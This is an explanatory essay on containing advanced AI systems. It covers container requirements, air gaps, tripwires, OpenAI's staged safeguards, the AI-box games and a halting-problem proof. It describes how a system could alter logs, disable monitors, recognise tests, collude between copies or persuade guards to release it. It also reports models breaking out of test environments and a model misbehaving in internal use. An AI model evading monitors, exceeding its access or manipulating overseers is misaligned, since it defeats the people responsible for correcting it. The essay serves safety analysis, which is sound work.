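Developers learn how a program behaves by running it. Babcock and colleagues expect this to hold for AGI too, because careful design complements testing but can't replace it. But they warn that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". If a system can interfere with the computers around it, and its goals give it a reason to, it may do so during the test that would have revealed the danger.

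One example is a highly capable system that plays Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is a high score. Human players have found bugs that let them skip levels or set the score to the largest number the game can store. The system would use these too, because bugs are as much a part of its world as running and jumping. If it found that tampering with the computer running the game raised the score further, it would do that as well. It might eventually discover the internet, where other copies of the game have low scores that it could improve. It could do all this without having been given a harmful goal or intending to escape.

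Babcock and colleagues infer that a wide range of possible systems, though not all, would share certain aims during a test, even if their goals were very different. A system that knows about the test will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property the developers are testing for. It will probably want control of the test environment, and if it suspects a world exists outside, it will want some influence there.

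A version of the problem exists even if AI never has such aims. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers have to let it attack something. If they leave a connection open, the model can hit a real target, as happened at more than one company in 2026. That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable.

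The solution is to run the test where a bad result does little damage. Babcock and colleagues argue that a system that understood its situation could find ways to avoid being switched off, and they describe containment as the problem of making the off switch work. They are replying to some commentators who think developers can already test safely because they can always switch the computer off.

### Six requirements for a container

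Babcock and colleagues list six things that a container must do, even if the system is far more intelligent than expected. Each guards against a different failure, and a test of Alder, the invented model from earlier, can illustrate these failures.

- The container must block every unintended way in or out. An internet connection is the obvious one, but hardware can also give off radio signals, and disks can hold data from earlier work. Without this protection, Alder could affect outside computers. It could also pick up the answer to a test problem from somewhere, and its developers would credit it with an ability it doesn't have.
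- It must protect logs and debugging information. Otherwise, engineers who looked inside the system would see what Alder chose to show them rather than what it had computed.
- It must support reliable checks, including tripwires, which are automatic monitors that shut the system down when something looks wrong. Alder must not be able to remove the tripwires or study them closely. Without them, engineers might learn of an attempted break-out only after it had succeeded.
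- It must make tests reproducible, so that the same inputs give the same result. Suppose Alder deletes a file once and never again. If engineers can't rerun the test with extra instruments, they can't find out why it happened or whether they have fixed it.
- It must allow a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state. Otherwise, something that Alder left behind could affect the next test, or the next model.
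- It must keep simultaneous tests apart. If two copies of Alder could communicate, they could agree on their answers, and developers would mistake this for independent confirmation.

Much of this list is about getting trustworthy results rather than preventing escape. If developers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, they will give it access themselves, even if it has never crossed the boundary. Results are also harder to reproduce with today's agents than with a game-playing program, because a live website may change between runs. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, OpenAI now trains its models on stored copies of web content, which should help with both reproducibility and isolation.

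### Why an air gap is not enough

An air gap meets most of the first requirement but almost none of the others. Disconnecting a cluster from the internet does not stop a system from altering its logs, disabling its monitors or changing the hardware it runs on. An air gap is also harder to maintain than it sounds. Babcock and colleagues point out that developers may create a connection to work around a technical problem, and that the technology for blocking stray radio signals is rarely used outside the military.

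Some information has to cross the gap, or the test would be pointless. If Alder's developers read its reports and install the code it writes, it influences the outside world through them. Babcock and colleagues therefore suggest that, past some level of intelligence, nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system. One reason is that people playing the role of an AGI have talked others into releasing them. At a still higher level of intelligence, even the logs need careful handling.

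Their alternative is defence in depth, which surrounds the system with several different barriers. The inner layer might be a sandbox and the outer one a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits how much control its programs have over the real one. The system must break through the inner layers before it can attack an outer one, and alarms give developers a chance to shut it down in between. No single layer is good enough on its own. For the follow-up paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtual-machine product they looked at had had a critical flaw in the previous two years.

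All this is a reason to add other protections to an air gap rather than do without one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a separate objection. He told *Fortune* that physically disconnecting AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would be worth it.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

Earlier proposals for containing AGI were so burdensome that competing projects seemed unlikely to adopt them. Babcock and colleagues therefore sorted containment measures by how much they burden the developer, and gave fuller examples in 2017.

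| Level | Cost to the developer | Examples | Who might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, comparable to adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, sandboxes | Teams that don't expect their system to be AGI |
| Medium | Noticeable, but within the same order of magnitude | Extra supervision in real time, specialised hardware, stopping the system from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs | Teams that know they may have a human-level system |
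| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | Allowing only a few yes-or-no answers, running the whole system in encrypted form, putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach | Teams that need to contain a superintelligence |

OpenAI's recent monitoring would probably count as medium. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also had to rebuild the environments in which it trains and tests models, which delayed research and left many jobs on hold.

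The case for light containment is that a measure protects nobody if researchers won't use it. Babcock and colleagues warn in the 2017 paper that a researcher who finds a container too awkward may disable something critical to get her work done. Light measures also suit a team that doesn't expect to build AGI, since it will accept only small inconveniences. The container then only has to hold until the team notices what it has built and can move to something stronger.

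The team with the least warning therefore also has the weakest container. If the new system is only somewhat better than the last at finding security flaws, light containment with good alarms may give the team enough time to respond. If the system is far more capable than expected, Babcock and colleagues think light measures are unlikely to be enough. The choice between starting with strong or light isolation therefore depends on how likely large jumps are and how quickly developers would notice one.

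### What changed in 2017, and an objection in 2018

In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues more explicitly describe containment as a tool for developing and testing systems with more lasting safety properties. They agree with critics that it is not a long-term solution. One such property is value learning, in which a system learns what people value and acts to further it. Another is corrigibility, which means that a system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist. A system with both properties would not need a container, but developers are unlikely to get them right on the first try. Even if every container eventually fails, that would undermine the case for containment only if the failure came before the tests were done.

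The guidelines divide the problem into seven parts: the threat model (the goals and abilities the system might have), the balance between security and usability, the choice of barriers, how to keep one barrier's failure from causing the others to fail, human error and manipulation, sensitive information, and tripwires.

Babcock and colleagues' advice on sensitive information is outdated. They recommended withholding anything that could help a system escape, such as manuals for its own software, books on psychology and personal details about the researchers. They thought this was feasible because researchers control everything a contained system learns from. But developers now train language models on enormous collections of public text, which are likely to include many such manuals and books. Babcock and colleagues did anticipate one conflict, since a system can't learn what people value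 without also learning things that would help it manipulate them.

Tripwires have become more practical. The 2017 paper distinguishes technical tripwires, which react to events such as a program running where it shouldn't, from semantic ones, which react to the content of a system's thoughts or plans. Semantic tripwires seemed premature at the time because nobody knew what algorithms an AGI would use. OpenAI now has something close to them. According to Help Net Security, its classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

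Babcock and colleagues also feared that developers would ignore or switch off a tripwire that gave too many false alarms. OpenAI has a rule that addresses this. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A fast-acting system could still do a lot in that time.

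Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018), in *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, object that containment controls may not work together. They use "stovepiping" to mean building controls separately, so that the controls share no information and leave unguarded gaps between them. Suppose one team sees an odd network request from Alder and another sees a missing entry in Alder's logs. Each team might dismiss its finding as a glitch, but anyone who saw both would stop the test.

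Pittman and colleagues did not test any containers, and they support their point mainly with analogies to attacks on voice assistants and image classifiers. Babcock and colleagues had already proposed combining different barriers with intrusion detection. Still, the design problem Pittman and colleagues raise is real, because the obvious fix can make things worse. If every control relies on the same login service, for example, one flaw in that service can defeat them all. OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems in 2026. A sensible compromise is to keep the barriers separate and send all their alarms to the same people.

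### The open letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, a group of scientists published an open letter calling for the isolation of AI models as an immediate measure, after models from several companies had recently broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, author of a standard AI textbook. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported about 400 signatories on the first day. InfoCom, in *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), counted 499 on 19 October.

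dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the three demands:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems" and should at first keep these models behind an air gap by default.
- Governments and experts should help to set up an international body. It would set standards for alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and for forms of containment that allow more access than an air gap does. It would also keep a record of containment failures.
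- Organisations must report security incidents involving a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

Together, the first two demands amount to a form of staged containment. It differs from most company policies mainly in that an outside body, rather than the developer, would set the conditions. InfoCom reports that the signatories want developers of already connected models to weigh the actions they permit against their limited ability to predict what a model will do.

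The letter is also narrower than Babcock and colleagues' proposal. It applies to "cyber-capable" models, which InfoCom describes as those able to find and exploit software flaws, rather than to AGI as such. This focus is practical because testers can measure hacking ability more easily than generality, and hacking is the ability most likely to defeat a sandbox. But the rule could miss a model that was poor at hacking and very good at manipulating people or designing pathogens. Since testing for hacking ability is itself risky, the default would also have to cover untested models.

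Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*, this was because he believes the recent incidents came mainly from engineering mistakes, not from an existential threat posed by AI. The signatories also blame poor security practice and say that safer test environments could have prevented the breaches. But they blame the models' behaviour too, and expect more damaging incidents unless developers change course. Someone who accepts LeCun's explanation still has a reason to want better containment, but less reason to want a new international body.

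Another difficulty is how long "at first" would last. The body that would approve safer forms of access doesn't exist yet, and a company that followed the letter strictly might keep its models disconnected for years while governments negotiated. The signatories consider voluntary pledges insufficient, according to TVN24, but until governments act, their first demand also depends on companies choosing to comply.

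### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a form of self-imposed staging. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and sets out four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous actions or requests, and monitoring. The balance among these layers changes as a model moves through the stages.

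Sandboxing is the most important safeguard in the research stage. OpenAI trains frontier models without access to the live internet, inside restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and several network boundaries, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. This control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

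A team should have to show in writing that its work is safe before it continues training a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documents would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of past misbehaviour. The eventual aim is to produce safety cases, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development if a model reaches "Critical", the most dangerous level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

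Internal deployment gives a model much more freedom, because employees can let it use more of the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. Sandboxing offers less protection at this stage, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, supported by system safeguards and live monitoring for attempts to evade security or leak data. The decision about whether a model is ready therefore depends most on evidence about its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether a model gets round explicit refusals, attacks systems outside its task, misleads users, takes destructive actions or obeys unauthorised requests from other agents.

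When OpenAI deploys a model externally, it has to guard against misuse by strangers as well as misbehaviour by the model, and at a much larger scale. It can't vet every user, so it probably relies more on monitoring and on blocking safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

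The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgement. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision. So the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the model has passed. Under the October letter, an outside body would at least set the standard.

OpenAI has proposed staging by capability as well as access. In an essay of 30 November 2026, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it suggests that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before AI passes each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models. Capability thresholds cover a case that staged access misses, in which a model becomes more capable while it stays in the research stage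 and its container stays the same.

Each time OpenAI widens a model's access, it relies less on barriers that engineers can inspect and more on a prediction of how the model will behave. The prediction matters most just before the model gets the new access, but it is also hardest to make then because there is no record of how the model behaves with that access. OpenAI says a central research question is how well its alignment measurements apply to unfamiliar situations.

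### The comparison with pathogens and nuclear material

Staged containment resembles how other fields handle dangerous materials. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Students grow harmless bacteria on an open bench at the lowest level, while staff in sealed suits handle the Ebola virus behind airlocks at the highest. Nuclear regulators sort material by type and quantity, so ten kilograms of plutonium requires stricter protection than a hundred grams.

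The most useful part of the comparison is how laboratories treat unknown samples. When a hospital sends in material from an unexplained outbreak, laboratory staff take extra precautions until they have identified it, then move it to a suitable containment level. Babcock and colleagues recommend much the same for a new AI system.

The comparison fails at identification. A microbiologist can inactivate a virus and still read its genes, and an inspector can weigh plutonium without setting off a reaction. Developers can examine a model's parameters without running it, but with current methods this reveals little about what the model can do. For most purposes they have to run it, which brings back the testing problem. Unlike a virus, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

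A hazard rating also lasts longer for physical materials. Plutonium will be about as dangerous next year as it is today, but a model can become more dangerous when its developers train it further, connect it to new tools or improve its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A review therefore applies only to the version and setup reviewed. Stealing plutonium also leaves the inventory short, whereas a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place.

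OpenAI accepts some of these limits. It treats safety cases as a goal and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

### How much three reviews can catch

Adding more stages helps only if their reviews catch different things. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous and must pass three reviews before it gets full access. Each review misses 30% of dangerous systems. If the reviews fail independently, the chance that a dangerous system passes all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The chance that the new system is dangerous and gets full access is 10% of that, or 0.27%.

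Now suppose that any dangerous system that passes one review passes all of them. The second and third reviews then catch nothing, and the risk is 10% × 30%, or 3%. That is about eleven times as high as before, even though the number and accuracy of the reviews are the same. In both cases, there is a 3% chance that the system is dangerous and passes the first review, so the first increase in access should be small enough that a mistake does little harm.

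Real reviews are likely to fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose that a fifth of dangerous systems can recognise this kind of review and behave well throughout it. To catch 70% of all dangerous systems, each review must catch 87.5% of the rest. Three such reviews leave a risk of about 2%, and a fourth would hardly change it, because almost all the remaining risk comes from systems that none of the reviews can detect. The company would do better to replace the third review with a different kind of check. Even if the new check caught only half of dangerous systems, the risk would fall to about 1.1%, as long as it caught the systems that recognise the reviews as often as the others.

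OpenAI's experience suggests that different checks find different faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions rather than single steps. It then restored limited access. Internal use worked as a further check because employees were using the model for real work instead of repeating the earlier tests. However, the model had already misbehaved inside the company by the time anyone knew about the problem.

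A model's ability to recognise tests could weaken several reviews at once, although it doesn't always make the model look safer. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests had made them look worse than they were. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models. But a test that can err in either direction is a poor basis for deciding that a particular model is safe enough for wider access.

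Outside reviewers can add variety if they look at different evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work four organisations will do inside OpenAI. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. The assessors will study different questions, but they will get some of the same data and documents that OpenAI's researchers use. If an important record is missing or wrong, they and the company could make the same mistake.

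A company could measure how often its reviews miss the same flaws. It might train 100 small models with deliberate flaws and put each through two reviews. If each review misses 30 models and the misses are independent, about nine models should get past both. If nearly 30 do, the second review catches almost nothing that the first missed.

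## The view that no container holds a sufficiently capable system

Developers can add layers to a container and vary their reviews, but some researchers think these measures will stop helping once a system is far more capable than the people guarding it. One argument is that a container has to let something out to be useful. Another is that the system could persuade its guards to release it. The most ambitious argument is a mathematical proof that no program can always tell in advance whether another program will do harm.

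### Why a perfect seal is pointless

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers concluded that perfectly sealing an AI system inside a virtual world is impossible, or at least pointless. He was considering a proposal to build the first AI systems in a simulation, ideally with nothing leaking out, and release them only if they seemed benign. Nobody gains anything by building a system that has no effect on people. At a minimum, somebody has to observe it, and the information they receive can change what they do.

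A superintelligent system that can talk to its developers could describe the diseases it would cure if they gave it access to the outside world. It might be telling the truth, and the developers would have a way to grant access, since many of the system's benefits depend on it. If the system can't talk to them but has read human writing, it could work out how they think and then act in ways that lead them to release it. Developers would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well as out. They would even have to hide the fact that somebody designed the system's virtual world, and quirks in the design might reveal that. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would.

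The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a related point about speed in 1993. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. Every minute they spend considering his last message gives him almost two years to plan the next one. Eventually he would give them helpful advice that also let him escape.

Today's developers have already given their models that information by training them on public text. But the dilemma implies only that a useful system must have some influence on people, and it leaves open how much. A thermometer, for example, influences the doctor who reads it without being able to persuade her of anything.

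### Systems that only answer questions

One response is to make the channel very narrow. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analysed an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions. Developers can restrict it further by limiting its answers, and Yampolskiy suggested in the same year that a confined system should answer only yes or no.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, so the system can only choose between two courses that people already had in mind. Suppose engineers ask whether a bridge design will survive a gale. A false "yes" could lead to deaths, but the system can't add a feature of its own to the design or tell the engineers anything else. Ten answers can single out one of 1,024 outcomes, and twenty can single out one of about a million. If there are few enough questions, the developers can list everything the system could bring about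 through its answers, which they couldn't do for a conversation.

The restriction makes the system much less useful. A page of text has roughly 3,000 characters, so even if compression reduced each character to a single bit, the engineers would need about 3,000 questions to extract one page, and they would have to know what to ask. Such a system could check a design that people already had but would be poorly suited to producing a new one. It also couldn't write and run programs, which is much of what companies now sell.

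Nick Bostrom, one of the three authors, later suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all the oracles agree. This allows longer answers, but it fails if the oracles independently arrive at the same manipulative answer.

An oracle may also have goals of its own. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, describes the argument that answering correctly means picking out a few true beliefs from among a huge number of false ones, which is a search directed at a goal. Stuart Russell adds that an oracle would have a reason to escape, since it could then get more computing power and control which questions people asked it. Not every system that searches has such a reason, and the chess engine Stockfish searches for good moves without trying to get a faster computer. But nobody knows in advance whether a much more general system would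 be like Stockfish, so developers can't treat narrow answers as a substitute for the other barriers.

Armstrong and colleagues found that even this limited kind of AI presents "considerable challenges". Russell nevertheless wrote in 2019 that if people knew superintelligence was only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with constrained answers and no internet access rather than a general-purpose agent.

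### The AI-box games

Restricting answers matters most if conversation is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claimed that a greater-than-human mind could take over a person's mind through a text-only terminal. Sceptics replied that a guard could keep refusing to let it out, so he devised a game to test this.

In the AI box game, two people exchange text messages, usually for two hours. One plays an AI in a box and the other plays the gatekeeper, and the AI wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release it. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, though threats within the story are allowed. The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly, so a trick doesn't count. Yudkowsky's rules also require the gatekeeper to take part in the conversation and forbid,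 for example, turning away from the screen to listen to classical music.

Yudkowsky played the AI in the early AI-box games and reported that he had talked gatekeepers into letting him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, he quotes two baffled readers. One said they could have typed "No" every few minutes while looking at other web pages, and the other suspected that the tests were faked, since the gatekeeper could earn $10 by refusing. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, later reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, so the AI stayed contained in one of the two games.

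It is hard to learn much more from these games because the rules forbid the players from revealing anything except the result unless both agree. An outsider can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument that would also work on a trained guard, or to one that worked only because it was a game. For example, a player might have argued that losing would teach the public to take AI risk seriously. A gatekeeper could have good reason to concede a game on those grounds, but the argument would give a guard no reason to release a dangerous system.

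There are also too few games to give a useful success rate. If an AI player wins three games out of five, the player's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players are volunteers who find the question interesting, and people may be keener to write about a surprising win than about two hours of refusals.

The games could overstate or understate how easily a real system would get out. A gatekeeper who loses forfeits a few dollars, whereas a real guard might endanger many people, so the games probably make release too easy. But the AI player is only human and has only two hours, whereas a real system might talk to many guards for months and would have something valuable to offer. The company employing the guards also wants to release the system eventually.

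The games are therefore decent evidence against the claim that no sensible person would ever open the box, since a single genuine case refutes it. They are weak evidence of how often a trained team would do so. Even a low rate can matter. If each of 20 guards has a 5% chance of giving in and any one of them can release the system, the chance that somebody does so is about 64%. If the guards work in ten pairs and both members of a pair must agree, the chance falls to about 2.5%, provided they decide independently. A second guard would not help against an argument persuasive enough to work on everybody.

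### A proof from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the mathematical argument, which doesn't depend on human weakness and is based on a result by Alan Turing. Some computer programs eventually stop, or halt, and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that always correctly determines which will happen, for any program and any input. Turing showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

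Suppose somebody has written a halting checker, a program that correctly determines whether any given program halts on any given input. A programmer can use it to write another program, called Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running for ever if the checker outputs "halts" and stopping if it outputs "runs for ever". When the programmer runs Contrary on its own text, either output from the checker is wrong, so the checker can't exist.

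Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm by showing that a perfect harm checker would also be a halting checker. The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm exists. Given any program and input, it always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm humans. A container could use it to block the harmful programs and allow all the others.
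2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then runs a routine that definitely harms people.
3. T can't harm anyone by itself, because it runs in isolation. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T halts, so HaltHarm harms people if T halts and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", T halts. If the answer is "harmless", T runs for ever.
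5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm can't exist.

Checking a program for harm can be as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742. A short program could test the even numbers in order, stop at the first exception, and then do something terrible. The program would cause harm only if the conjecture is false, so a perfect harm checker would have to settle the conjecture.

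To connect the proof to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program that a computer can run, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that it can harm people in at least one way. Predicting whether such a machine will do harm then includes predicting what arbitrary programs will do. They conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning no single algorithm can solve it in every case.

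### What the proof leaves open

The result rules out a checker that works for every possible program, but developers need to know only about the one they have built. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras's theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and engineers have formally verified much more complicated software, including an operating system.

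Alfonseca and colleagues' example of a hard case supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting, and no general procedure can identify them all. In 2021 the best known machine with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others of that size behaved so irregularly that nobody knew whether they would stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. But the difficulty grows extremely fast with size. The six-state record in 2021 was more than 10^18267 symbols, and a frontier model is far more complicated than either machine.

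CSER also argues that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. This would remove an assumption the proof needs, but it is hard to reconcile with how companies use AI now, since coding agents write and run new programs all day. Formal verification also works best on software that people wrote to be verifiable, whereas training produces billions of parameters that nobody designed individually. CSER accepts that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, even though the theorem doesn't imply it.

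However, a checker can approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest without determining whether they are harmful. It would reject the Goldbach program, and the developers would lose very little. Turing's result doesn't rule out such a checker, because it is allowed to reject some harmless programs. The difficulty is commercial, since a strict checker might reject nearly every useful program.

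The definition of containment matters even more. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The requirement to allow harmless actions makes the problem impossible. Without it, a strategy that blocks every action would succeed. Their theorem is therefore about a perfect filter, not a barrier such as an air gap, which treats harmless and harmful actions alike. The proof even relies on such a barrier, because in step 3 program T can't harm anybody while it is isolated.

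Yuan (2021) reports that Manuel Alfonseca, the lead author, also expects full control of AGI to be impossible. Since AGI would be equivalent to a human being, he asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Prisons suggest a different conclusion, because walls and locks can hold people whose behaviour nobody can predict. Prisoners sometimes escape because of faults in the building or the staff, not because prediction is incomputable.

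Engineers can also formally verify the container instead of the AI inside it. The software that enforces a boundary can be small and simple, and engineers can design it so that its properties are provable. The proof covers only what they included in their model of the system, so it may miss a hardware fault or a cable that somebody plugged in by mistake.

The original claim has also become narrower. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), the first draft, called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract says this only of "total containment", and a new passage explains that approximate solutions may exist. At best, people would have to accept an error rate that is as small as they like but never zero. Some of the publicity went much further. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, from IMDEA Networks, one author's institute, announced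 that the team had shown that controlling such a system would not be possible.

The proof is most relevant when something useful leaves the box. If Alder writes a program and Alder's developers want to run it outside, the air gap no longer helps them, and they have to judge whether the program is harmful. They can examine it, restrict it or refuse to run it, but they have no method that always gives the right answer. This is Chalmers's dilemma again, in that a container can hold a system nobody understands, but people need some understanding of its outputs to use them safely.

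### The proposal not to build it

If developers can neither contain a superintelligence nor rely on it to behave well, the obvious conclusion is that they should not build one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw this conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction.

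*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by MIRI researchers, bases its case mainly on alignment. The researchers argue that nobody knows how to make a very advanced system share human aims, and that present methods fail even at easier tasks, such as stopping models from lying to users. They also argue that governments should find even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much smaller risks.

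The agreement would start with the United States and China and aim to include every other country. It would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones at that scale. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they get more out of the same computation.

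Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking the specialised chips that AI training needs. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the prohibited level, but under three weeks to pass the lower threshold.

Scher and colleagues list the agreement's drawbacks. It would give up beneficial uses of AI, end the American lead, expose some sensitive information to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. The halt might last for decades. They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it, and that further technical progress could make it harder to enforce. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company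 caught up.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from having all three at once. He would allow powerful "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of them, such as a highly intelligent but narrow system for designing drugs. Developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful, while developers of more limited systems would get legal protection.

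Aguirre would also cap the computation used to train AI and to run it. The cap on running speed matters for Vinge's prisoner, because a system that thinks only slightly faster than its guards has less time to outwit them. Chalmers had also suggested slowing down a simulation if the systems inside it looked dangerous.

Aguirre thinks such an AI would be inherently uncontrollable because people could neither understand nor predict it. As the prison example shows, this doesn't follow for a system that stays isolated. His argument is more convincing for a system that does most of the world's work, which is the use he mainly has in mind. He argues that many of the dangers, including mass unemployment and extreme concentration of power, would remain even if AGI reliably did what people wanted. A container doesn't protect against those dangers either once the company decides to let the system out.

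Both a halt and a container depend on enforcing a boundary, and inspectors might overlook a hidden cluster just as engineers might overlook a flaw in a sandbox. The difference is that when a halt works, there is no superintelligence to exploit a flaw. That is a considerable advantage, but a halt needs the cooperation of nearly every government, whereas a company can isolate its next model without anyone else's agreement.

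### Early systems and borrowed time

Supporters of containment can accept most of these arguments about superintelligence. They propose containing early AGI, which might be roughly as capable as its developers, and Babcock and colleagues never offered containers as a permanent solution. The philosopher Chalmers called leakproof containment unattainable, but he agrees with them about early systems and in effect proposed staged containment. He thought it reasonable to expect an initial period in which people could observe such systems without giving them control over the world. If the systems behaved well, developers could first allow limited communication, and later give them physical machinery and access to their own code.

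The rejoinder is that containment is needed most where it is least feasible. A weak system is easy to hold but does little damage if it gets out, and a very capable one is the reverse. Suppose that four generations of a system all try to escape, and that damage is measured in arbitrary units:

| Generation | Damage if it escapes | Chance the container holds | Average damage prevented | Average damage remaining |
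|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Third | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 9,500 |

With these invented numbers, the container prevents as much damage in the fourth generation as in the third, so removing it would be foolish. But the damage it fails to prevent is 950 times as high in the fourth generation as in the second. A developer who relied on the container's good record with the first two generations would badly underestimate the damage from the fourth.

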